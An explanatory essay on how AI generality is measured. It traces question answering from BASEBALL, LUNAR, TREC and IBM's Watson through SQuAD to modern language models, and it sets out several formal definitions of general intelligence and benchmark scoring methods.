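# Measuring progress from narrow question-answering systems to general language models

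## What makes a question-answering system narrow or general?

Question answering (QA) is the task of correctly answering a question asked in ordinary language. In 2011 Watson, a QA system from the computer company IBM, beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could do almost nothing else. The language models of 2026 can answer quiz questions, write computer programs, prove theorems and carry out long tasks without being rebuilt for each job. It is natural to call them more generally intelligent than Watson, but it is harder to say how much more, and in what sense.

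Watson was a narrow system, one that performs well only on the kind of task its engineers built it for. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict text. Users prompt it by describing a task in words, sometimes with a few worked examples. The same model can translate a letter and then look for the fault in a program. Generality is the range of different tasks a system does well without anyone rebuilding it for each.

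Researchers compare systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credited benchmarks with driving much of the progress in AI, because every system faces the same items and the test is inexpensive to rerun. He also noted that a team that optimises for one number tends to take shortcuts on everything the number leaves out.

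### Performance and generality

Performance is how well a system does a given task. A high score on one kind of task does not establish whether the system is general. On the task of answering questions in ordinary language, four familiar systems each have a different combination of performance and generality.

| | Answers questions poorly | Answers questions well |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A pocket calculator | Watson |
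| General | An early language model, such as ChatGPT in 2023 | A current language model |

The calculator is in the weak column only because of the task chosen. It does sums without error but cannot accept a question in words.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), presents a finer version of this grid. It describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Its grid has two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than every human. On a test of English writing, for example, the system is compared with people who are fluent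 in English.

"Levels of AGI" rated AI systems as of September 2023. It classed calculator software as not AI. It rated Watson as a Competent narrow system and ChatGPT as an Emerging general one, so Watson ranked one level higher on performance but covered a narrower range of tasks. ChatGPT and its rivals reached the Competent level at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. No general system was rated Competent. The ratings are too old to settle where a 2026 model belongs.

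Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that range alone made the language models of the day AGI, since they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct has range without enough performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects that the two columns in Morris and colleagues' scheme make generality a yes-or-no property. It proposes five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Grades seem right for a comparison over time, because a yes-or-no label cannot show progress across the wide range between a quiz machine and a system that can do most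 human mental work.

### Four senses of "general intelligence"

People who say AI has become more generally intelligent may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

In the plainest sense, generality is breadth of competent performance. A system is generally intelligent at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. It may be far better on a few. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or provide sound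 comparisons with people.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in an older sense. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of intelligence test tended to do well on others that looked unrelated, and he proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, *g*, explained the correlations. Researchers extract this factor, which is common to success on all the tests, from many people's scores using a method called factor analysis. *g* therefore describes differences within a group of test-takers. If every system improved by ten points on every test, the correlations would not change. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this literature.

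For Chollet, intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, and skill itself is only its product. His measure runs over a chosen scope of tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task and ω is the value placed on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability; the sum runs over all such curricula. The remaining terms are shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

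- P, for priors, is the share already present in the system before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share still missing from the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

A system's score on a task doubles if it needs half the priors and experience to reach the same skill, other things equal. Chollet did not offer this as the only correct definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

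The most ambitious sense is expected reward over all computable environments, from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They imagine an agent π that exchanges signals with an environment μ. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns observations and a numerical reward. A game, a puzzle or an exam can all take this form. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

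where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. Simple environments therefore dominate. Legg and Hutter use the chess computer Deep Blue to show the effect. Its V for chess is very high, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and in almost all the others Deep Blue earns little. An agent that merely keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation would rank above it.

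Nobody can calculate Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, K, in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think a definition should capture the concept cleanly, and tests can then approximate it. Chollet objects to the scope of their definition. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a plane but bad at finding the longest one, and they cannot really handle shapes in four dimensions. On this view, human intelligence is a broad but specialised ability, and a measure of it has to start from tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether a human would score very high on Υ.

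A program can gain breadth without becoming more general in Chollet's sense. Chollet describes a program that stores past situations in a table, each with the right response, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough stored examples, it can play any video game well. Suppose its developers now fill the table for fifty more kinds of task. The program becomes much broader, because it passes the threshold on fifty tasks that it used to fail. But it still learns in the same way, and the fifty-first task will need just as many examples as the fiftieth, so it has gained nothing in Chollet's sense. Morris and colleagues can partly avoid this result by including the learning of new skills in their list of tasks, but then their judgment of the program's generality depends heavily on that one entry.

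### The case for dropping "intelligence"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluation should target generality rather than intelligence. They find three assumptions behind the usual tests and say that only the first, generality, is necessary. Generality is the aim of a system that does many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks will continue to represent what matters. Realism is the belief that a hidden property, intelligence, produces the good scores.

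Their formal definition uses a probability distribution Q over tasks and a model's score f(t) on task t, from 0 to 1. The model's generality is the expected value of f(t) when t is drawn at random from Q. The definition includes no hidden property or permanent list of tasks. If scores on different tasks correlate, overlapping demands among the tasks could explain it, and by Occam's razor there is then no need to posit intelligence as a common cause. As evidence about usefulness, they note that models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's paper, are not reliably the ones people prefer on LMArena, a benchmark of human preference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we would expect the same mismatch if the puzzles measured something real that users seldom need.

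Dhar and colleagues say that an average is not enough, since two models with the same average may fail on quite different tasks, one on trivial items and the other on the hardest. They therefore add a second quantity, the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes along a scale of difficulty. This quantity makes sense only alongside the average, because a model that succeeds at only the very easiest tasks has a tiny spread and so is rated as highly general.

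The more serious objection is that the result depends on Q, which nobody has specified. Suppose a Watson-like system scores 0.9 on quiz questions and 0 on everything else, while a language model scores 0.6 on everything. If quiz questions make up 80 per cent of Q, the Watson-like system scores 0.72 overall and beats the language model's 0.6. If they make up 10 per cent, it scores only 0.09. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing, which leaves open what the sample should represent, as Morris and colleagues had already done. Generality is easier to observe than intelligence, but measuring it still requires deciding which tasks count.

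### From higher scores to more general intelligence

The claim that AI has gained a great deal of general intelligence since Watson usually starts from test results. Getting from there to the conclusion takes five steps:

1. Scores on the tests rose.
2. The scores reflect ability.
3. The abilities share something general.
4. The size of the rise is measurable.
5. The rise holds outside the tests.

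Each step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. The lookup table above has excellent scores, but if the test's makers meant it to measure learning, the scores reflect something else. The test then lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

The third step is essential if "general intelligence" means *g*, but nearly unnecessary if it means breadth, since counting tasks doesn't require a common cause. Dhar and colleagues would welcome dropping the step. But a shared ability would give a reason to expect good results on untested tasks, and without one, the only reason is that those tasks resemble the tested ones.

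Measuring how much more general one system is than another requires a suitable unit. Percentiles rank systems against people, but they do not show whether moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile is a larger or smaller gain than moving from the 90th to the 99th. Υ would give every agent a single number, but no program can compute it. Chollet's formula cannot be computed either, because he defines priors, experience and generalization difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, which Υ also uses.

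Morris and colleagues put DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, at the Expert level because it drew better than most people can. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

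## What could earlier question-answering systems do, and how was it measured?

Programs that could answer questions in English existed about fifty years before Watson. The early ones were narrow because each drew on one small set of facts that its makers had prepared. Later tests used large collections of documents, then the full range of quiz-show topics, and developers had to find new ways to score the programs.

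### Questions about one database

BASEBALL answered questions about a single season of American League games, using the month, day, place, teams and score of each game. Green, Wolf and colleagues explained in *Baseball* (1961) how the program reduced every question to a "specification list" of attributes and values. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became four entries: Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7 and Place = ?. The program searched for games that matched the filled entries and printed whatever stood under Place. Some questions took several searches. To find how many days in July had eight teams playing, the program listed and counted the teams for each day, then counted the days with eight.

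The program could not handle "and", "or", "not", "most" or "highest", or a question with more than one clause. Green and colleagues estimated that it could still answer millions of meaningful questions, even with every number limited to two digits. That count is a poor measure of breadth because all the questions concern the same table of games.

LUNAR gave geologists access to a database of 13,000 entries on chemical analyses of the Apollo moon rocks. It was meant to let them ask, for example, for the average concentration of aluminium in a type of rock without learning the database's codes. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, reports that LUNAR answered 78 per cent of questions correctly in a 1971 demonstration. It failed on 12 per cent because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in its dictionary, and on 10 per cent because of serious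 problems with grammar or meaning. Users phrased their questions freely, but these figures exclude comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions that the database did not cover. Woods adds that nobody ever fully tested the system in daily use.

### TREC and the scoring of open questions

The question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST began in 1999, had systems search a large collection of documents instead of a prepared database. NIST's *Question Answering Track* describes the first task, in which systems received 200 factual questions and returned up to five ranked snippets for each, of at most 50 or 250 bytes. A question scored 1 if the first snippet contained the answer, 1/2 if the answer first appeared in the second, 1/3 if it first appeared in the third, and so on, or 0 if no snippet contained it. The system's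 overall score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was the average across all questions. For example, a system that answered one question in its first snippet, another in its third, and failed to answer a third question would score (1 + 1/3 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.44.

Human assessors decided which snippets were right, and Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that they had legitimate differences of opinion even about short factual answers. Scores were also hard to compare from year to year. Voorhees reports in *Question Answering in TREC* that the best systems answered about 70 per cent of the questions in the first year and about 65 per cent in the second, but she counts the second result as a large improvement because the task had become much harder.

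In 2002 the organisers stopped accepting snippets and required the exact answer. They also introduced a confidence-weighted score, which Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, describes as a test of whether a system can recognise when it has found a correct answer. Each system gave one answer per question and sorted its answers from most to least confident. With Q questions,

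score = (1/Q) × Σ (number correct among the first i answers ÷ i)

where i runs from 1 to Q. Suppose a system gets two of three questions right. If its wrong answer comes last in the list, it scores (1 + 1 + 2/3) ÷ 3, or 0.89. If the wrong answer comes first, it scores only 0.39. The number of correct answers is the same in both cases, and the difference lies entirely in how well the system judged its own work.

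### One clue through Watson

On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants see a clue, and the first to press a buzzer after the host has read it may answer. A right answer earns the clue's value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so contestants must judge whether to answer. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) sampled 20,000 clues and found 2,500 distinct types of answer, such as a film, a chess manoeuvre or a country. The 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues, and looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2 per cent. The IBM team therefore built DeepQA, the software architecture behind Watson, to propose many answers from ordinary text and weigh the evidence for each.

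Take the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

**Question analysis.** The program parses the sentence and looks for the focus, the part that the right answer could replace to make a true statement. The focus of this clue is "He". The program also looks for a word that names the type of answer, but the pronoun in this clue reveals little about the type. The program splits some clues into parts, answers each part separately, and then combines the results.

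**Candidate answers.** Next the program searches its stored encyclopedias, newswire, literary works and databases, since it had no internet connection during play. It collects several hundred names, titles and phrases from the results as candidates. Ferrucci and colleagues tuned the search so that the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of questions. The later steps could not answer the other 15 per cent correctly, because they only chose among the candidates they received. A quick filter then cuts the list to roughly 100.

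**Evidence scoring.** The program searches again for each remaining candidate, adding it to the query, and more than 50 components score the passages it finds. One passage reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Ford and Nixon get almost the same score from a component that counts shared words, with extra weight for rare ones, and from another that measures the longest matching stretch of text. A third component compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage. Nixon moves ahead of Ford because the answer to the clue must be the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon.

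Other components correct different mistakes. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a check on dates removed Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For the country that shares Chile's longest land border, a simple search engine favoured Bolivia because a border dispute had been in the news. Geographical evidence and more reliable sources ranked Argentina first. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a slide presentation with the same title as the article, describes an error about the type of answer. A clue asked for "this liquid" around a cell's nucleus, and the program at first rated "plasma" far more likely than "cytoplasm" to be a liquid. WordNet, a database of word meanings, did not list a fluid as a kind of liquid, but the program had learned that link from large amounts of text, so it could use a passage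 that called cytoplasm a fluid.

**Merging.** Different strings may name the same answer, as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe" do. The program combines their evidence so that it does not rank them against each other.

**Confidence.** Each candidate now has a list of evidence scores x₁, x₂ and so on. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe how the program turns them into a probability of being correct:

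E = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−E))

The IBM team trained the weights β on 25,000 old clues with known right and wrong answers. If the evidence for Nixon summed to 2.2, the confidence would be 0.90, while a sum of −1 for Ford would give 0.27. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods for this step, but this formula, called logistic regression, worked best.

The program buzzed in if its highest confidence exceeded a threshold set by a separate strategy component. Near the end of a game, that component simulated the rest of play to determine whether buzzing in was worth the risk.

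No single component accounted for most of Watson's accuracy. Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, tested the full system on 3,508 unseen clues, and it answered 71.1 per cent correctly. With all 50 evidence scorers removed, it answered 50.0 per cent correctly. Removing any one scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The developers did not look at the test clues, which guarded against tuning the system to them.

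### Precision and the decision to stay silent

Ferrucci and colleagues measured Watson by percent answered, the share of clues it chose to answer, and precision, the share of those answers that were correct. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers percent answered and, if more confident answers are more often correct, raises precision. Plotting precision against percent answered at every threshold gives a curve. The end of the curve, where the system answers every clue, is its plain accuracy.

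An invented set of ten clues shows how the curve works.

| Clue | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right |
| 2 | 0.93 | right |
| 3 | 0.90 | right |
| 4 | 0.84 | right |
| 5 | 0.78 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.71 | right |
| 7 | 0.60 | right |
| 8 | 0.45 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.30 | right |
| 10 | 0.15 | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.80, the system answers four of the ten clues, all correctly, for 100 per cent precision at 40 per cent answered. With a threshold of 0.50, it answers seven and gets six right, for 86 per cent precision at 70 per cent answered. If it answers all ten, precision falls to 70 per cent. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the three policies score 4, 5 and 4 points, so the threshold of 0.50 is best.

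Two systems with equal accuracy can have very different curves. Ferrucci and colleagues imagine two systems that would each get 40 per cent of questions right if they answered them all. One has perfect confidence estimates, so its precision rises to 80 per cent when it answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about. The other's confidence estimates are meaningless, so its precision stays at 40 per cent however few questions it answers.

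The curve shows that Watson's more confident answers were more often right, but it does not quite test calibration, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence turn out right 80 per cent of the time. Halving every confidence would have left the order of the answers, and therefore the curve, unchanged, but with a fixed threshold of 0.50 Watson would then have answered almost nothing. It needed both good ordering and calibration to play well. The evidence for calibration comes more from Watson's training, which fitted the confidences to known right and wrong answers.

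To set a human standard, the IBM team analysed nearly 2,000 past *Jeopardy!* games and plotted each winner's precision against the share of clues they answered. Ferrucci and colleagues call these points the "Winners Cloud". The team started with PIQUANT, an IBM system that had ranked among the top three to five at TREC. Four people had worked on it for six years, but its results on *Jeopardy!* clues were very poor.

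| Contestant or system | Share answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Full Watson, as tested by Brown and colleagues | 100% | 71.1% |
| Typical winners of past games | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 straight wins | 62% | 92% |

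Speed improved even more than precision. In 2008 DeepQA took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. By 2010 the team had spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, and more than 85 per cent of answers took five seconds or less. Precision was improving more slowly by then, because the remaining errors were either very hard to fix or specific to a few clues.

The comparison with people somewhat favours Watson. A human winner's share counts only the clues on which that person beat two rivals to the buzzer, whereas Watson's share in these tests counts every clue it chose to attempt, with no competition. Jennings must have been willing to answer many clues that a rival reached first, so 62 per cent understates how many he could have attempted. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge this difference in counting. The 2010 version won 64 per cent of its practice games against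 former contestants, but they judged it not yet good enough for the very best players.

### The match

Watson played two televised games against Jennings and Brad Rutter, broadcast on 14–16 February 2011. According to TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*, Watson won the first game with $35,734, against $10,400 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings. Over both games, Watson made $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600. In an informal poll of 26 colleagues for Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*, half had picked Watson to win, and the widest margin anyone predicted was $25,000, less than half the actual margin.

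Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* recounts that the category was US cities, and the clue asked for one whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks signalling very low confidence. Its choice of a Canadian city shows that the category title carried too little weight in the final ranking. With confidence that low, Watson would normally not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but this was Final Jeopardy, the closing clue that every player has to answer.

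A less famous error seems more revealing. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser, who had lost a leg, and Watson answered "leg". Lieberman (2011) reports in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* that Ferrucci blamed the word "oddity". Recognizing what is odd about a body requires knowing what is ordinary, which texts seldom state. Watson's evidence scorers had found the right passage, but Watson lacked the background knowledge to make sense of it.

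Some of Watson's score may have come from its speed on the buzzer, which it pressed with an electrically driven plunger. Jennings wrote in *Slate* after the match that the quickest thumb usually wins games between good players, and that a machine's thumb made this worse. David Gondek of the IBM team replied that Watson waited for the signal that opened the buzzers, whereas the best human players anticipate it from the host's voice. A person who timed the press perfectly could beat the machine, but had to do so clue after clue. Buzzer speed could have a very large effect on the score. If three contestants want to answer exactly the same clues, the one who is always first gets all of them, although all three know the same amount.

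Watson's betting also helped it. Murdock and Tesauro describe methods for working out where the Daily Doubles were, the hidden clues on which a player can bet heavily, and for deciding how much to bet. In the second round of the first game, Watson found both and answered them correctly. Its final $77,147 therefore reflects answering skill, but also reaction time, wagering and luck. Ferrucci and colleagues had said before the match that a game or two could not measure question answering in a statistically meaningful way. The blind tests on thousands of clues are much better evidence of what Watson could do.

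### From quiz clues to patients

IBM wanted DeepQA to work beyond television, and the team had already tried it on TREC questions. In 2008, when DeepQA got over half of *Jeopardy!* clues right, it managed only about 35 per cent on TREC, although the TREC questions were much more simply worded. The team spent a few weeks adding components from older TREC systems and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions, which raised accuracy above 60 per cent. In 2010 the same process raised a better version of DeepQA from 51 to 67 per cent. Ferrucci and colleagues fairly present this as proof that the architecture is adaptable. The results also show that skill on one set of factual questions carried over only partly to another until engineers adapted the system.

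Applying Watson to medicine was a larger step. A few months after the match, Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) reported a demonstration in which Watson received a patient's details one by one. As these came to include blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut, its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73 per cent confidence. The demonstration used only one prepared case, so it did not test how accurately Watson could diagnose patients.

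Patients' cases posed a problem because they do not resemble quiz clues. In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) point out that the answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue usually appears in some document along with the evidence for it, so a system has to find the document and extract the answer. They contrast this with the case of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys, low haemoglobin and red blood cells of normal size. No document discusses her, so a doctor has to combine several general facts: the kidneys produce the hormone erythropoietin, a shortage of it causes anaemia with normal-sized cells, and low haemoglobin indicates anaemia. Together these facts suggest that she lacks erythropoietin.

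IBM built WatsonPaths to make such chains. It split the description into separate findings, asked Watson short factual questions about them, such as what type 1 diabetes causes, and joined the answers into a graph. Another program then estimated which conclusion the whole graph best supported. The developers needed a medical dictionary, rules for negation ("no fever") and laboratory values, and case descriptions that medical students had marked up by hand. When the system was tested on unseen cases, only 71 per cent of the findings and relations it extracted were correct, and it found 65 per cent of those present. WatsonPaths still answered questions from medical exam preparation significantly more accurately than Watson alone, but the questions were multiple-choice, so it did not have to generate a diagnosis itself.

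The medical effort went badly commercially. A University of Texas audit, made public in 2017, found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on a cancer adviser that used Watson, and the centre never used it on patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division. Bad management and awkward hospital records contributed to the failure, so it doesn't reflect the technology alone. But it fits the TREC result that each new field required its own engineering.

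### Reading comprehension and "human parity"

By the time WatsonPaths was published, most research on question answering had moved to neural networks that learn the whole task from examples. Their main benchmark was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The model received each question with its paragraph, and the answer was a stretch of words in that paragraph. This removed two of Watson's hardest jobs, finding the right document and deciding when not to answer, because the paragraph was supplied and every question had an answer.

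SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with one of the crowdworkers' answers, after the scoring program strips out punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Say the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Without the article the reference has four words. Both of the model's words are in it, so precision is 1, and they cover half of it, so recall is 0.5. F1 combines the two:

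F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67

The program takes the best F1 against any of the reference answers and averages the result over all questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues' own model reached an F1 of 51 per cent in 2016. In January 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba each announced a system that scored higher than humans on exact match, at 82.65 and 82.44 against 82.30. Both systems were still behind on F1, at roughly 88.5 against 91.2, though journalists wrote headlines about machines that read better than people. Google's language model BERT also passed the human F1 score before the end of the year.

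The human score on SQuAD is a questionable measure of reading comprehension. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated it by marking one crowdworker's answers against those of others. The exact-match score was 82.30, and most mismatches arose because one person included a few extra words and another did not, as with the monsoon trough. A model that equalled the human score therefore agreed with the reference answers as often as another crowdworker did. A model can even score above a careful reader by learning where crowdworkers tend to cut a phrase.

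Jia and Liang had already shown in 2017 that a good score might require little reading comprehension. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not change its answer. For example, when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model they tested correctly answered John Elway from the original paragraph. It switched to Jeff Dean after they appended a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". They produced these sentences by changing the names and numbers in a question, inventing a matching answer, combining the two into a statement and having crowdworkers correct the grammar.

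Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75 to 36 per cent. When Jia and Liang also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, chosen to lower scores the most, the average for four models fell to 7 per cent. People also lost accuracy on the altered paragraphs, but far less. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned to find the sentence that shared the most words with the question and take a phrase of the right type from it. This usually works on ordinary paragraphs. SQuAD's construct validity as a test of reading was weaker than its scores suggested. These models are long out of use, and the results do not describe the language models of 2026.

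In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions that look answerable from the paragraph but are not. A strong system scored 86 per cent F1 on the old version and 66 per cent on the new one. Systems again had to judge when to decline a question, as they had at TREC in 2002 and on *Jeopardy!*.

### What the tests left out

Watson's blind tests are solid evidence that it could answer factual clues of one style correctly about 71 per cent of the time, and that its confidence estimates could separate its better answers from its worse ones. SQuAD supports an even narrower claim, that systems could find a phrase in a paragraph when the phrase was known to be there. In both cases the developers knew the form of the question years in advance and had thousands of solved examples to train on. An answer was a name or a short phrase. None of the tests required a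 paragraph of explanation, a plan or a working program, and none included a kind of task that the system had not been prepared for.

In some *Jeopardy!* categories, the host explains a special rule before the clues begin, and human contestants pick up the task from that one spoken instruction. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of "Decode the Postal Codes", where each clue is a word made of two postal abbreviations and contestants must name the states. The clue "Vain" stands for Virginia and Indiana. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave such categories out of Watson's match, along with all clues that used pictures or sound.

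## How do Watson and language models compare on the same questions?

Unlike Watson, a language model can take on a new task from a sentence of instructions. Researchers moved in stages from programs built only to answer questions to general models that have many other uses too.

### Question answering without a purpose-built program

In 2018, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce proposed in *The Natural Language Decathlon* that many language tasks can be written as questions about a text. Their benchmark, decaNLP, covers ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and judging whether a review is favourable. To request a translation, the user supplies an English sentence and asks, "What is the translation from English to German?" One network learned all ten tasks and used the question's wording to identify which one to perform, but it was still trained on solved examples of every task.

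OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had no such training. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of text from the web. To test it on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, the researchers wrote a few example questions with their answers, added a new question and let the model continue the text. GPT-2 got 4.1 per cent right, which would be a very low score for a purpose-built system. It got 63.1 per cent right on the 1 per cent of questions where it was most confident, so its confidence helped identify which answers were likely to be correct.

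Watson searched stored text for every clue. In 2020 Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer tested how well a model could answer with no text to search. They further trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, on questions and answers alone, so any fact in its answers had to come from those numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, also answered without search. It needed no further training, and its prompt held at most 64 example questions with answers. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a collection of questions written by quiz enthusiasts. The last row shows a 2020 system that could search Wikipedia.

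| System | Help with the task | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Examples in the prompt | 4.1% | – |
| T5 | Training on the benchmark's questions | 36.6% | 60.5% |
| GPT-3 | None | 14.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3 | 64 examples in the prompt | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG | Training on the questions, plus search | 44.5% | 68.0% |

With 64 examples, GPT-3 beat both specially trained systems on TriviaQA and lost to both on Natural Questions. The way people phrase search queries may explain part of this difference. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) cites an item that asks in what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The accepted answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and the question doesn't specify ice hockey. A model can learn the benchmark's unstated assumptions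 by training on thousands of such items, but it can learn few of them from 64 examples. Quiz writers have rules for removing this kind of ambiguity.

These scores are now out of date. In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each of which at least one run of an OpenAI model had got wrong. GPT-4o scored about 38 per cent at the launch, and GPT-4.5 reached 62.5 per cent in early 2025. Google DeepMind researchers later cut the set to 1,000 checked questions, called SimpleQA Verified. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 per cent on this smaller set. These models all answered without searching the web. A version of GPT-4o with web search had already reached 90 per cent on the original set, so most of the remaining errors concerned facts that a model could look up.

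### Language models on quiz questions

Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3 would have easily beaten IBM Watson on Jeopardy! (probably)*, gave GPT-3 the clues from the 2011 match and reached the conclusion in his title. This is the most direct comparison with Watson but also the least trustworthy, because the clues and answers had been online since 2011 and GPT-3 could have seen both in training.

In *GPT-3 vs Water Cooler Trivia participants*, Waldoch (2021) tested GPT-3 on 156 questions from his own company, which sends weekly quizzes to office teams. At least 500 people had answered each question, and he deliberately included some of the very easiest and very hardest. He used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt. Players type free-form answers, which the company grades partly by hand. GPT-3 got 73 per cent right, against a user average of 52 per cent, but 37 per cent of participants had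 beaten 73 per cent on their latest quiz. Another model of the period, J1, got 55.4 per cent, according to *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*. With so few questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so J1 was not clearly better than the average player.

GPT-3's mistakes resembled some of Watson's. It missed all three questions that asked for a pair of rhyming words. When a question specified a five-letter answer ("yield"), it gave two words totaling eight letters. Each question opened with a short alliterative hint, and GPT-3 answered a few correctly only after the testers deleted the hint. Waldoch compares this with Watson's Toronto answer.

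O'Leary made a more formal comparison in *AI Magazine* in 2023, testing ChatGPT and Google's Bard on the original contest clues. According to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026), both matched or beat Watson. The clues had been online for even longer by then, and O'Leary noted the possible contamination but could not control for it.

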